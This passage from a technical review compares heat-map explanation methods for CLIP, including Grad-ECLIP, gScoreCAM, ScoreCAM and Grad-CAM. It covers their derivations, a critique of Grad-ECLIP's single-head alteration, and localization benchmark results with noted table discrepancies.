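Most of this gap must come from what the calculation leaves out, and the normalization step is a likely cause. Zhao and colleagues took Grad-CAM's tokens before this step, whereas Grad-ECLIP's value vectors are computed after it, so patches with unusually large values could dominate Grad-CAM's maps. Their switch from twelve attention heads to one could also contribute, because it changes the gradients. Running Grad-CAM on normalized tokens would separate the two causes, but Zhao and colleagues don't report doing this.

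### The version for ResNets

In CLIP's ResNets, Grad-ECLIP uses the attention pooling layer in the same way, but with the averaged vector in place of the class token. The channel weights are the gradient of the score with respect to that layer's attention output, and the map has the same resolution as the last convolutional grid.

The linear approximation covers fewer operations here than in a ViT, because only a linear projection and the division by the embedding's length come between the attention output and the CLIP score. No MLP follows the attention layer, and no residual connection adds the output of earlier layers.

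The relation to Grad-CAM is also closer, because no normalization step separates the grid from the attention pooling. In the earlier notation, where $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the image embedding and $W^h_k$ is the direction in which head $h$ moves the embedding for channel $k$, the gradient-value product at position $i$ is

$$\sum_k A^k_i \sum_h W^h_k\cdot g$$

This is $Z$ times the value Grad-CAM gives the position before ReLU, if the attention weights stay fixed and we ignore the position vectors and constant terms. For the same $g$, Grad-ECLIP's map is then Grad-CAM's map multiplied by the spatial weight, so it is blank wherever Grad-CAM's map is blank.

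The example maps for RN50 fit this, since Grad-ECLIP marked similar parts of the objects to Grad-CAM but with less background noise. Zhao and colleagues give no localization scores for Grad-ECLIP on ResNets, so the size of the improvement there is unknown.

### The version for words

CLIP's text encoder is also a transformer. It takes the text embedding from the end-of-text token, which serves as the class token. Grad-ECLIP computes the gradient of the score with respect to this token's attention output, then multiplies it by each word's value vector and spatial weight to get one number per word. For a photograph of a dog with the text "A dog is playing with frisbee", "dog" and "frisbee" got the highest numbers.

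In this version, the image affects only the channel weights, and the spatial weights depend only on the text. The same caption can still give different word maps for different images, because the gradient contains the image embedding.

Grad-ECLIP also applies to other models whose attention output is roughly linearly related to the final embedding. Zhao and colleagues applied it to an ordinary ViT classifier, with the class score as the target, and to BLIP, another image-text model. For the frisbee photograph, BLIP's map put more weight on the dog, while CLIP's put more on the frisbee. The current method doesn't fit ALBEF, which mixes image and text features in additional attention layers after its encoders.

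### What the spatial weight contributes

Zhao and colleagues tested Grad-ECLIP on 12,419 ImageNet images with outlined objects, once with the loosened spatial weight and once with a weight of 1 at every position. Average precision, in the table below, measures how well the map ranks object pixels above background pixels. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels the map correctly assigns to object or background. Mask overlap is the intersection over union between the pixels the map assigns to the object and the outlined object.

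| Measure (%) | Without spatial weight | With spatial weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing accuracy | 83.6 | 89.0 |
| Energy on the object | 44.1 | 60.0 |
| Average precision | 51.6 | 56.6 |
| Pixel accuracy | 73.7 | 70.6 |
| Mask overlap | 33.1 | 28.7 |

The spatial weight suppresses the background, which explains the large gain in energy. It also lowers values on parts of the object whose keys aren't similar to the class token's query, so the map covers less of the object, and pixel accuracy and mask overlap fall. The weight is worth keeping for finding one reliable point on the object, but the map may show the object's outline better without it.

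Grad-ECLIP reaches 83.6% pointing accuracy with the channel weights alone, and adding the spatial weight raises this by 5.4 points.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how CLIP's performance changes when they alter the image according to the map. Deletion removes pixels in order of their map values, highest first, and insertion adds them to an empty image in the same order. Each of the 100 steps changes 0.5% of the pixels. The measure is the average accuracy during insertion minus the average accuracy during deletion, so higher is better. On 50,000 ImageNet images, the result was 0.137 with the spatial weight and 0.118 without it. On COCO, where CLIP had to find the right image for a caption, it was 0.033 with the weight and 0.001 without it.

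Cui and Fan got the opposite result on 1,000 ImageNet images. After they deleted the 10% of pixels that ranked highest in the map, CLIP still recognized 51.6% of the images when the map used the spatial weight and 49.1% when it didn't, so the pixels ranked highest without the weight affected recognition slightly more. After they inserted the top 50%, CLIP recognized 39.7% of the images with the weight and 45.7% without it.

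Their test changed 10% of the pixels at a time, so it doesn't measure the placement of the very highest points, which the spatial weight makes more accurate. It also replaced deleted pixels with random values. These differences may explain part of the disagreement, but neither paper compares the two procedures. It is therefore uncertain whether the spatial weight improves deletion and insertion results on ImageNet.

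For words, both groups found that the spatial weight helps. Cui and Fan removed five tokens from each of 1,000 captions, in order of importance, so a larger fall in the CLIP score means that the map had identified more important words. The average score, multiplied by 100, fell from 30.7 to 21.1 with the spatial weight and to 22.0 without it.

### How many layers to use

The derivation splits the score into one part per attention layer, so Grad-ECLIP can in principle make a map for every layer and add the maps up. Zhao and colleagues tested this on COCO using the difference between insertion and deletion. For the word maps, they inserted or deleted one word at a time, in five steps. CLIP's task was to find either the image for a caption or the caption for an image.

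| Layers used, counted from the last | Image maps, finding the image | Image maps, finding the caption | Word maps, finding the image | Word maps, finding the caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.051 | −0.006 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.053 |
| 4 | −0.044 | −0.065 | 0.025 | 0.064 |
| 6 | not tested | not tested | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| 8 | −0.183 | −0.244 | 0.030 | 0.077 |
| 10 | −0.141 | −0.187 | 0.028 | 0.063 |
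| 12 | −0.146 | −0.187 | 0.012 | 0.028 |

For two layers, the difference between the insertion and deletion results that Zhao and colleagues report is 0.035. They print it as 0.025, apparently by mistake.

Image maps are best with the last layer alone and much worse with four or more. The image test stops when half the pixels have changed, so the deletion images always show at least as much of the picture as the insertion images. Even a random order of pixels would probably give a negative value, so a negative value doesn't mean that a map is reversed.

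Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the features of earlier layers, which carry less meaning and add noise. The formula itself may also fit earlier layers less well. In the last layer, a patch can affect the score only through the class token's attention output. In earlier layers, it can also affect the score indirectly, by passing information to other patches from which the class token later gathers it, and the formula leaves out this indirect effect.

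The text encoder's word maps, by contrast, improve as more layers are included, up to eight, so Zhao and colleagues use eight. They don't explain why the encoders differ. One possibility is that the end token collects information about some words in earlier layers, so the last layer alone misses them.

### Running time

Grad-ECLIP takes 0.0165 seconds per image on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, and Grad-CAM takes 0.0114 seconds. For the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, this comes to about 14 minutes for Grad-ECLIP and 10 for Grad-CAM. The backward pass adds little to either time because it stops at a late layer instead of continuing to the pixels. Zhao and colleagues measured 0.0117 seconds for raw attention, slightly longer than Grad-CAM even though raw attention needs no backward pass, so differences of a few ten-thousandths of a second are probably noise. RISE, which uses random masks,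 took 6.24 seconds per image on the same card, about 380 times as long as Grad-ECLIP.

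## Does Grad-ECLIP explain the original CLIP or an altered one?

Grad-ECLIP computes its maps from an altered version of CLIP. The last attention layer of ViT-B/16 divides its 768 channels among twelve heads, each with 64 channels and its own softmax. Zhao and colleagues run this layer with a single head, which uses one softmax for all 768 channels. They keep the trained weights without retraining.

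In *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, a preprint from May 2026, Cui and Fan argue that Grad-ECLIP is a variant of older attention-based methods and, separately, that its maps explain an altered model instead of the original CLIP. Both develop attention-based methods themselves, and they write that the work began when reviewers asked them to compare those methods with Grad-ECLIP.

### The equivalence with attention gradients

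The proof of the first claim is short. With one head, the class token's attention output is $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$, so if $a_i$ rises by a small amount and the other attention weights stay fixed, $o$ moves in the direction $v_i$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i} = \sum_c \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}\,v_{ic} = \sum_c w_c\,v_{ic}$$

The right-hand side is Grad-ECLIP's map before ReLU and without the spatial weight. Cui and Fan therefore take the gradient with respect to the attention weights directly, multiply it by Grad-ECLIP's spatial weight, and call the result Attention-ECLIP.

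They ran their deletion and insertion tests with both versions of CLIP. The two versions' accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet images never differed by more than 0.6 percentage points, or six images. Their average scores on the 1,000 captions, measured as the cosine multiplied by 100, differed by less than 0.001. Cui and Fan attribute these differences to rounding, implementation details and random processes.

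They also describe Attention-ECLIP as simpler, because it doesn't need the sum over channels. This mainly simplifies the code, since backpropagation to the attention weights still computes the same sum.

Grad-ECLIP therefore belongs with the methods that use attention gradients, such as GAE, which Zhao and colleagues call GAME. As Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) describe it in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, GAE sets negative gradients to zero, multiplies the rest by the attention weights, averages over the heads and combines all layers. *LeGrad* (2024) presents another method that uses gradients with respect to attention maps and merges the results over layers. Unlike GAE, Grad-ECLIP uses one layer, one head and a loosened spatial weight.

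This part of the critique concerns Grad-ECLIP's novelty. The equivalence doesn't show that its maps are wrong, because two ways of computing the same numbers are equally right or wrong.

### The argument about the altered model

Cui and Fan's second claim rests on four premises:

1. Grad-ECLIP computes its maps from a model with a single-head layer.
2. This model performs much worse than CLIP.
3. A map from a substitute model can explain the original only if the two models behave alike. Methods such as the original CAM retrain the altered network to ensure this, but Grad-ECLIP doesn't.
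4. A map should fit the performance of the model it comes from, so a model that barely detects a match shouldn't produce a clear map of it.

Zhao and colleagues say they changed the heads, so the first premise isn't in dispute. For the second premise, Cui and Fan measured how often CLIP classified 10,000 ImageNet-v2 images correctly. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right class is among the five highest scores.

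| Version of CLIP | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.90 | 83.39 |
| One head in the last layer of the image encoder | 2.22 | 5.23 |
| One head in the last layer of the text encoder | 51.93 | 80.50 |
| One head in each of the last eight layers of the text encoder | 31.29 | 57.38 |

With one head in the last layer of the image encoder, CLIP can hardly classify images. The change harms the text encoder less, but Zhao and colleagues use the text encoder's last eight layers for their word maps, so the last row is the relevant one.

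Individual scores changed in the same way. Two matching image-text pairs scored 29.1 and 35.1 in the original model (again multiplied by 100) and about 17.5 each in the altered one. Cui and Fan also paired the second image with the first text, which doesn't describe it, and that score rose from 16.3 in the original to 22.5 in the altered model. The altered model therefore gave the second image a higher score with the wrong text than with the matching one.

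An example with two heads shows why merging them does damage. Suppose the first head has attention logits of 3 for a dog patch and 0 for a grass patch, so it gives the dog 95% of its attention, and the second head has the reverse. A merged head combines the logits, which makes the two patches equal, so each gets 50%. The first head's channels, which used to carry almost only the dog, now carry half grass, and the later layers were never trained on such a mixture.

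Merging also changes how sharp the attention is. Each head of ViT-B/16 divides its dot products by $\sqrt{64}$, while the merged head adds up twelve dot products and divides by $\sqrt{768}$. Its logit is therefore

$$\sqrt{12}\;\times\;\text{the average logit of the twelve heads}$$

Where all heads agree, merging them makes the differences between patches about 3.5 times as large before the softmax, so the attention becomes much sparser. If Zhao and colleagues observed the sparse attention in the single-head layer, merging the heads may cause part of the problem that their loosened weight is meant to solve.

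### Why a poor model can still give a good map

Altering the last layer affects less of the image map than one would expect from the fall in accuracy. The layer's queries, keys and values come from earlier layers, which Zhao and colleagues leave unchanged. The loosened spatial weight compares the full query with the full keys without the softmax, so the alteration doesn't change it. Only the channel weights change, because backpropagation starts from a different image embedding.

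Even this change is limited at the image embedding, where the gradient of the cosine points along $t - S\,u$. Here $t$ and $u$ are the text and image embeddings scaled to length 1. The angle between the gradient and $t$ is $\arcsin S$. For the first matching pair, this angle is 17 degrees in the original model ($S$ = 0.291) and 10 degrees in the altered one ($S$ = 0.176). The two gradients are therefore at most 27 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.89, even if the altered model classifies images poorly.

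The gradient then passes back through the final normalization and the small feed-forward network that processes each token after attention. The slopes of both also depend on the altered class token, so the channel weights may differ more than the gradients at the embedding do. Neither Cui and Fan nor Zhao and colleagues report how much they differ.

Cui and Fan explain the good maps differently. In their view, the gradient shows where the model should attend, and the loosened weight reduces the influence of where it does attend. They tested this by freezing every part of the single-head model except the attention weights, which they adjusted step by step to raise the score. As the score rose, the maps made by multiplying attention by its gradient improved. Grad-ECLIP's spatial weight could not change, because it depends on the queries and keys, which the experiment held fixed.

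The underlying point is still correct. In the earlier three-patch example, the loosened weight moved the peak to a patch that supplied less than 2% of the class token's attention output. Such a peak marks a patch that would raise the score if CLIP attended to it more. This would be a problem with any number of heads.

The fourth premise is weaker. Software scales a heat map to a fixed range, so the map can't show whether the score is high or low. A model may give an image a low score for "dog" even though all of that score comes from the dog. A map also reduces a model's behaviour to 196 numbers, so two different models can share one map, though Cui and Fan call that absurd.

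The third premise is a reasonable default, but a map can be checked more directly by changing the image according to the map and seeing how the original model responds. Both groups did this. Cui and Fan must have used the original CLIP in their test, because it recognized 71% of the intact images, which the single-head model could not have done. A map that comes from an altered model needs such evidence, but it isn't necessarily wrong about CLIP.

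### What Zhao and colleagues found about heads

Zhao and colleagues discussed the choice of a single head in 2025, before the critique appeared. They compared maps for "dog" and "car" from the single-head layer, the multi-head layer and each of the twelve heads. The multi-head maps marked the object and some of its surroundings, and the maps from individual heads marked different regions. They concluded that separate heads help CLIP encode context, while a single head selects the most important information.

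These are example images, without deletion or insertion scores for the multi-head version. They also partly support Cui and Fan. If the original CLIP uses context, a map that includes the context describes the model better than a cleaner map of the object alone. The single head may have made the maps easier to read by removing context that the score depends on.

### Keeping all the heads

The channel part of Grad-ECLIP doesn't actually require a change of model. With several heads, the attention output consists of the heads' outputs placed side by side, and head $h$ contributes $o^h = \sum_i a^h_i v^h_i$. The proof for one head applies to each of them. Summing over the heads gives

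$$\sum_h \frac{\partial S}{\partial a^h_i} = \sum_h w^h\cdot v^h_i = w\cdot v_i$$

where $w^h$ and $v^h_i$ are the parts of the gradient and the value vector that belong to head $h$. The right-hand side is again the full gradient times the full value vector. A program can therefore run the original CLIP, take the gradient at the joined attention output and multiply it by the values. The result estimates how the score would change if every head gave patch $i$ slightly more attention, by the same amount.

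The spatial weight is harder to carry over, because a patch no longer has one attention weight. In this example with two heads, the last column multiplies each head's gradient by its own attention before adding up:

| Patch | Gradient, head 1 | Attention, head 1 | Gradient, head 2 | Attention, head 2 | Sum of gradients | Sum of gradient × attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.5 |
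| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 | 3 | 1.7 |

Patch 2 has the largest sum of gradients, but including each head's attention moves patch 1 to first place. No single spatial weight between 0 and 1 can reproduce the last column, because patch 1 would need 1.25.

The last column follows most directly from the derivation, because its entries add up to $w\cdot o$. Cui, Fan and Chen use this product, averaged over heads and combined over layers, for an ordinary ViT classifier. In their example images, it worked well when two classes were present, with less background noise than GAE. With only one class, it failed to mark the whole object, and they had to add a second class to get a usable map. Keeping the heads and their true attention weights therefore doesn't guarantee a clear map, although Cui, Fan and Chen didn't test this on CLIP.

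Another option is to loosen the attention within each head by rescaling that head's similarities to run from 0 to 1. This would give a head with nearly even attention the same range as a very selective one. A program could instead keep Grad-ECLIP's current spatial weight and compute it from the original model's queries and keys. That weight pools the similarities of all heads, so it doesn't correspond to the attention of any single head.

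### Treating the last steps as linear

Grad-ECLIP's derivation also relies on approximations unrelated to heads. Zhao and colleagues assume that the steps after the last block are linear so that they can split the score into one part per layer. They support this assumption by citing two papers on random projections, one about large matrices and one about linear programming, but neither addresses the normalization in a transformer.

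The final projection is linear, but the normalization before it isn't. It subtracts the average of the class token's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which depends on the whole token. Normalizing two parts of the token separately would bring both to the same scale, even if one were much smaller than the other. The split works if the program divides both parts by the complete token's standard deviation, treated as a constant for that image.

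This affects what the map's values mean, but not the channel weights, which come from backpropagation through the real network. Zhao and colleagues write that the score is approximately $\sum_c w_c o_c$, but they chose the weights to match the score's slope, so the sum can be quite different from the score itself.

The difference can be calculated. In their equations, the final class token is $z = x + o$, where $x$ is what the token contained before the last attention layer. Multiplying $z$ by a positive number changes neither the normalized token nor the cosine, so the gradient $G$ of the score with respect to $z$ must be at right angles to $z$:

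$$G\cdot x + G\cdot o = 0$$

The part assigned to the last attention layer, $G\cdot o$, and the part assigned to everything before it, $G\cdot x$, always sum to zero, whatever the score is. For example, if we ignore the normalization and projection, and $x$ = (3, 0), $o$ = (0, 4) and the text embedding is (0, 1), the score is 0.8, but $G\cdot o$ is 0.288 and $G\cdot x$ is −0.288. A Grad-ECLIP map therefore shows which patches move the class token towards the text, but its values aren't shares of the CLIP score, even with the true attention weights.

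### The feed-forward network and the earlier layers

The equation $z = x + o$ also leaves out the feed-forward network. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) gives a more complete sum that includes both the feed-forward networks and the separate heads that Grad-ECLIP's derivation omits. The sum contains the initial class token, a term for each feed-forward network and a term for every combination of layer, head and image token.

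Leaving out the feed-forward terms seems to do little harm. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) reports that accuracy fell by only 1 to 3% when all these terms were replaced at once, each with its average over a dataset. The test covers only what the feed-forward networks add directly to the final class token, but in the last block they have no other effect because no layer follows. The scores of particular images could still change more than the small drop in accuracy suggests.

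Leaving out every layer but the last is a bigger omission. The same decomposition showed that the direct effects on the image embedding are concentrated in the last four attention layers, so a map of only the last one misses three important layers. The supplement to *LeGrad* (2025) argues for averaging over all layers, because some tokens have an influence in early layers that fades in later ones.

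Zhao and colleagues, however, found that adding layers made their image maps less faithful. But if they ran every included layer with one head, as the formula implies, each added layer also moved the model further from CLIP. Repeating the comparison with all heads in place would show whether the earlier layers add noise or whether merging their heads does.

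## Which method locates objects best?

Of the three methods, gScoreCAM has the best published results for drawing boxes around objects with CLIP's ResNets, and Grad-ECLIP has the best for finding a point on an object with a vision transformer. Neither paper compares the two. gScoreCAM was published in 2022, two years before Grad-ECLIP. In the Grad-ECLIP paper, Zhao and colleagues left methods that alter the image, such as gScoreCAM, out of their measurements, partly because they take so much computation. The published results are also hard to compare because the two groups used different encoders, datasets and measures, and two measures can rank the same methods in opposite orders.

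### How the tests score a heat map

For box accuracy, a program turns each heat map into a box:

1. It enlarges the map to the size of the image.
2. It keeps only the pixels whose value exceeds a threshold.
3. It finds the connected regions among these pixels and takes the largest.
4. It draws the tightest upright box around that region.

The box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the human-drawn box is at least 0.5. A box of the right size passes if it is shifted sideways by no more than a third of its width. A box entirely inside the human-drawn one passes only if it covers at least half of that box's area, so a map that marks only a dog's head will usually fail.

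The result depends on the threshold. For COCO and PartImageNet, Chen and colleagues used Otsu's method, which looks for the value that best separates the high values of a map from the low ones and does so for each map separately. For ImageNet-v2 they used a measure called MaxBoxAccV2:

$$\mathrm{MaxBoxAccV2} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{\delta\in\{0.3,\,0.5,\,0.7\}}\max_{\tau}\ \mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta)$$

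Here $\mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta)$ is the share of boxes that reach an intersection over union of $\delta$ when the map's threshold is $\tau$. The measure uses the true boxes to choose the best $\tau$ for each method, which slightly inflates every method's score.

Zhao and colleagues used images in which people had outlined the objects. The pointing game checks only a map's highest point, so Wang and colleagues proposed the energy measure, which uses the values of the whole map. Mask overlap compares the region the map marks with the outlined object.

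These measures can disagree. For example, suppose an object fills a two-by-two block in a grid of 16 positions. One map has a sharp peak on the object. The other covers the object evenly but also has a stray high value in the background.

| | Peaked map | Broad map |
|---|---|---|
| Values on the object | 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Values elsewhere | 0 | 1 at one position, 0 at the others |
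| Pointing game | Hit | Miss |
| Energy on the object | 100% | 78% |
| Mask overlap at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Box at a threshold of 0.5 | Wrong (0.25) | Correct (1.00) |

The peaked map scores higher on pointing and energy, while the broad map scores higher on overlap and boxes. The stray value doesn't affect the box because it isn't part of the largest region. With a threshold of 0.2, however, the peaked map would mark exactly the right four positions, so its overlap and box would both be perfect.

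### Boxes from CLIP's ResNets

Chen and colleagues used three localization tasks of increasing difficulty. The target was the main object in ImageNet-v2, an object from one of 80 classes in COCO's busier scenes, and a part of an object, such as a bird's wing, in PartImageNet. The text was the class name alone, except in PartImageNet, where the part name followed it. The table gives MaxBoxAccV2 for ImageNet-v2 and box accuracy for the other two, as percentages.

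| Method | RN50x16, ImageNet-v2 | RN50x16, COCO | RN50x16, PartImageNet | RN50x4, ImageNet-v2 | RN50x4, COCO | RN50x4, PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gScoreCAM | 56.61 | 20.83 | 16.34 | 58.76 | 22.17 | 16.22 |
| ScoreCAM | 57.78 | 20.43 | 15.76 | 57.99 | 21.31 | 15.39 |
| GroupCAM | 50.85 | 13.06 | 6.16 | 22.77 | 1.29 | 3.01 |
| LayerCAM | 43.70 | 9.19 | 12.42 | 47.01 | 9.87 | 13.36 |
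| Grad-CAM | 38.90 | 11.59 | 10.91 | 32.61 | 9.86 | 9.60 |

ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM do best on every task with both encoders, but their accuracy is still low. On COCO, about four out of five of gScoreCAM's boxes are wrong.

The ImageNet-v2 scores are much higher, but a fixed blob in the middle of every image scores 52.5% there without using the image or the text. Chen and colleagues took that figure from an earlier benchmark paper, so it may not come from exactly the same photographs. With RN50x16, ScoreCAM scores 5.3 points above the blob and gScoreCAM 4.1 points above it, while all the other methods score below it. gScoreCAM's 56.61% is therefore weak evidence that its maps locate the objects. COCO is a better test because its objects cover only 4.9% of the image on average, so a central blob should rarely match them, though Chen and colleagues don't report the blob's score on COCO.

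The difference between gScoreCAM and ScoreCAM is too small to rank them. On COCO with RN50x16 it is 0.4 points, and with about 14,600 test cases each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The order also reversed when Chen and colleagues, in their appendix, replaced Otsu's method with a fixed threshold for each CAM method, chosen on training images. ScoreCAM scored 20.74% and gScoreCAM 20.27%. They call the effect of the threshold trivial, and it is small compared with both methods' lead over Grad-CAM. With RN50x4, gScoreCAM leads ScoreCAM by 0.8 to 0.9 points on all three tasks, so it seems at least as good as ScoreCAM, which is slower.

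Both methods also do slightly better on ImageNet-v2 and COCO with RN50x4 than with RN50x16, which is larger and has a finer grid. A finer grid alone evidently doesn't make the boxes more accurate.

### The number and size of the objects

To find out where gScoreCAM does better than ScoreCAM, Chen and colleagues grouped COCO images by the number of classes they contain. They added labels from LVIS, a dataset with many more classes, and kept only images with one object per class. The overlap fell for every method as the number of classes rose, but it fell least for gScoreCAM. In images with four or more classes, gScoreCAM's median intersection over union was about 0.03 higher than ScoreCAM's and 0.07 to 0.10 higher than those of Grad-CAM and HilaCAM, an attention-based method.

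They also grouped the test cases by how much of the image the target covers. gScoreCAM had the highest overlap for targets covering less than a third of the image, while ScoreCAM did better on larger ones, which fits their observation that ScoreCAM's maps are larger. However, the groups are very uneven. On COCO, 13,814 of the 14,631 cases fall into the group with the smallest targets.

The appendix has a separate test on large scenes such as sky, sea and roads from the ADE20K dataset. With RN50x16, the average overlap was 0.216 for gScoreCAM, 0.190 for ScoreCAM and 0.141 for Grad-CAM. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that gScoreCAM also works for large targets. But these scenes cover 17.5% of the image on average, so most of them would fall in the "small" group of the other test. The two results therefore don't conflict.

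### Boxes from a vision transformer

gScoreCAM loses its lead on ViT-B/32. HilaCAM is the method of Chefer and colleagues that other papers call GAE or GAME, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass.

| Method (ViT-B/32) | ImageNet-v2 (%) | COCO (%) | PartImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HilaCAM | 47.79 | 12.82 | 11.80 |
| gScoreCAM | 45.26 | 12.73 | 10.67 |

On ImageNet-v2, both methods score below the central blob. An average COCO object covers only about two and a half of the 49 patches, so the coarse grid may explain part of this, but not all of it, because a newer method gets far better boxes from the same encoder. *What does CLIP see per token?* (Khan and Lee, 2026) reports a COCO score of 19.07% for TCLIP, which compares the final vector of each word with the final vector of each patch. TCLIP repeats this for 25 slightly shifted copies of the image and averages the realigned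 maps, which also makes up for some of the grid's coarseness.

### Discrepancies in the gScoreCAM tables

On COCO with ViT-B/32, gScoreCAM scores 12.73% in the main text but 10.10% in the appendix, while HilaCAM scores 12.82% in both. gScoreCAM therefore either nearly matches HilaCAM or trails it by 2.7 points. Khan and Lee repeat the 12.73% figure.

GroupCAM's COCO score with RN50x16 is 13.06% in the main paper but 4.52% in the appendix. It ranks third among the ResNet methods with the first value, behind ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM, and last with the second. Neither document shows which value is correct.

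The main paper has two tables with PartImageNet scores for RN50x16, and they differ on two variants of Grad-CAM. The first gives 2.93% for XGrad-CAM and 6.57% for Grad-CAM++, and the second swaps these numbers. *DecomCAM* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) supports the first table, with 1.77% for XGrad-CAM and 6.64% for Grad-CAM++, although it swaps the same two methods' COCO scores. ScoreCAM's result is 15.76% in one of the main paper's tables and 15.67% in the other, probably because someone transposed two digits.

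Chen and colleagues say they used 50,000 COCO validation images, but Yang and colleagues and Khan and Lee both say that set has 5,000. The smaller figure fits the 14,631 test cases better, because it gives about three named classes per image, while 50,000 images would give fewer than one for every three images.

The gScoreCAM paper also claims in its introduction that gScoreCAM is two to four times as accurate as every other method except ScoreCAM on all three datasets. But in the paper's tables, it is only 1.1 times as accurate as GroupCAM on ImageNet-v2 and 1.3 times as accurate as LayerCAM on PartImageNet. These discrepancies don't affect its clear lead over Grad-CAM in the ResNets.

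### Grad-ECLIP on outlined objects

Zhao and colleagues tested localization with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-S, the set of outlined ImageNet images they also used to test the spatial weight. They compared Grad-ECLIP mostly with methods for transformers. CLIPSurgery (Li and colleagues, 2023) changes the attention layers and then measures the similarity between the text and each patch. MaskCLIP computes a similar map from the value vectors of the last attention layer. M2IB searches for a compressed version of the features that keeps what the image and the text have in common.

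| Method (ViT-B/16) | Pointing (%) | Energy (%) | Average precision (%) | Mask overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 89.0 | 60.0 | 56.6 | 28.7 |
| CLIPSurgery | 57.6 | 39.8 | 46.1 | 34.7 |
| GAME (HilaCAM) | 47.1 | 44.4 | 40.7 | 8.9 |
| MaskCLIP | 40.4 | 14.1 | 45.6 | 24.8 |
| M2IB | 26.4 | 35.6 | 40.0 | 14.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 18.5 | 31.5 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| Raw attention | 12.2 | 13.2 | 28.8 | 0.1 |

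Grad-ECLIP leads on three measures, but CLIPSurgery leads on mask overlap. Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIPSurgery gives high values to nearly all of the object's pixels, as the broad map does in the small example. It therefore fills the outline well, but it also gives high values to pixels outside the object, and in 42% of the images its highest point misses the object. Grad-ECLIP's maps are closer to the peaked map, largely because of its spatial weight. Without that weight, its mask overlap rises to 33.1%, almost as high as CLIPSurgery's.

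Zhao and colleagues also report pixel accuracy, on which CLIPSurgery leads with 75.5% against 70.6%. This measure is hard to interpret because raw attention scores only 2.8%. If it counted all pixels, a map that marked nothing would score much higher than that, since it would get the whole background right.

Zhao and colleagues don't report a pointing score for always choosing the center of the image. That might also score well, since the object fills most of the picture in many ImageNet validation images, according to Wang and colleagues, who considered such images unsuitable for testing localization.

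### Grad-CAM finds the object but covers too little of it

Two independent comparisons suggest that Grad-CAM's low box scores in the ResNets are largely due to how much area its maps cover, and less to their position. Yang and colleagues played the pointing game with CLIP's RN50 on the 5,823 validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012. Grad-CAM's highest point was on the object in 82.9% of cases and ScoreCAM's in 67.3%, although ScoreCAM did better in the box tests.

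ScoreCAM's result could also have come from nearly equal channel weights. Yang and colleagues name cosine similarity as the target for their methods, and ScoreCAM's softmax would have produced such weights if it was applied to raw cosines.

The other comparison separates objects by size. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, tested seven methods on paintings without retraining CLIP. The two datasets, IconArt and ArtDL, have boxes around figures and symbols such as angels, saints and ointment jars. For each method, Schneider used the threshold that gave the best result. The size groups in the table require a lower intersection over union, 0.3, and "small" objects cover less than 1% of the image.

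| Method | Encoder | IconArt, 0.5 (%) | ArtDL, 0.5 (%) | ArtDL small, 0.3 (%) | ArtDL medium, 0.3 (%) | ArtDL large, 0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPSurgery | RN50x16 | 14.8 | 30.2 | 20.7 | 49.5 | 74.9 |
| LeGrad | ViT-B/32 | 13.7 | 25.5 | 17.8 | 42.8 | 70.4 |
| gScoreCAM | RN50x16 | 11.2 | 17.3 | 8.9 | 36.8 | 66.3 |
| ScoreCAM | RN50x16 | 10.4 | 16.7 | 6.7 | 30.6 | 64.6 |
| Grad-CAM | RN50x16 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 10.6 | 38.5 | 27.9 |

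For small and medium objects in ArtDL, Grad-CAM does slightly better than gScoreCAM at the lower requirement, and it falls far behind only on large objects. IconArt shows a similar pattern. Grad-CAM scores 6.7% on small objects and 25.1% on large ones, compared with 6.8% and 60.2% for gScoreCAM. This is as expected, because ReLU leaves only a small part of the image marked in Grad-CAM's maps, and a small box can fit a small object but not a large one.

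Chen and colleagues found gScoreCAM clearly better than Grad-CAM on small targets, but they count targets that take up as much as a third of the image as "small". That group would probably include most objects that Schneider counts as medium or large.

gScoreCAM and ScoreCAM are also close in Schneider's figures. gScoreCAM is slightly ahead at the stricter requirement on both datasets, but ScoreCAM is ahead on IconArt at the looser one, with 24.1% against 23.4%.

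CLIPSurgery beats both by a wide margin with the same encoder, which weakens the claim that gScoreCAM is the best way to locate objects with CLIP's ResNets. Part of the margin may come from the implementation. Schneider describes the masked images' scores as cosine similarities and doesn't mention CLIP's scaling factor, so both masking methods may have had the same problem with the softmax.

Schneider then asked 33 people, most with at least basic training in art history, to mark the relevant region in paintings and rank the seven maps by how well they matched it. The study used seven paintings, with two texts for each. CLIPSurgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM had the best average ranks, followed closely by gScoreCAM. Grad-CAM was near the bottom with its variants Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM. People's rankings agreed strongly for concrete targets such as the flowers in a Monet (0.83 on a scale from 0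 to 1), but varied widely for "lustful". People seem to judge a map by how much of the region it covers, which also affects box accuracy, since a map that marks one correct spot leaves most of the region they drew empty.

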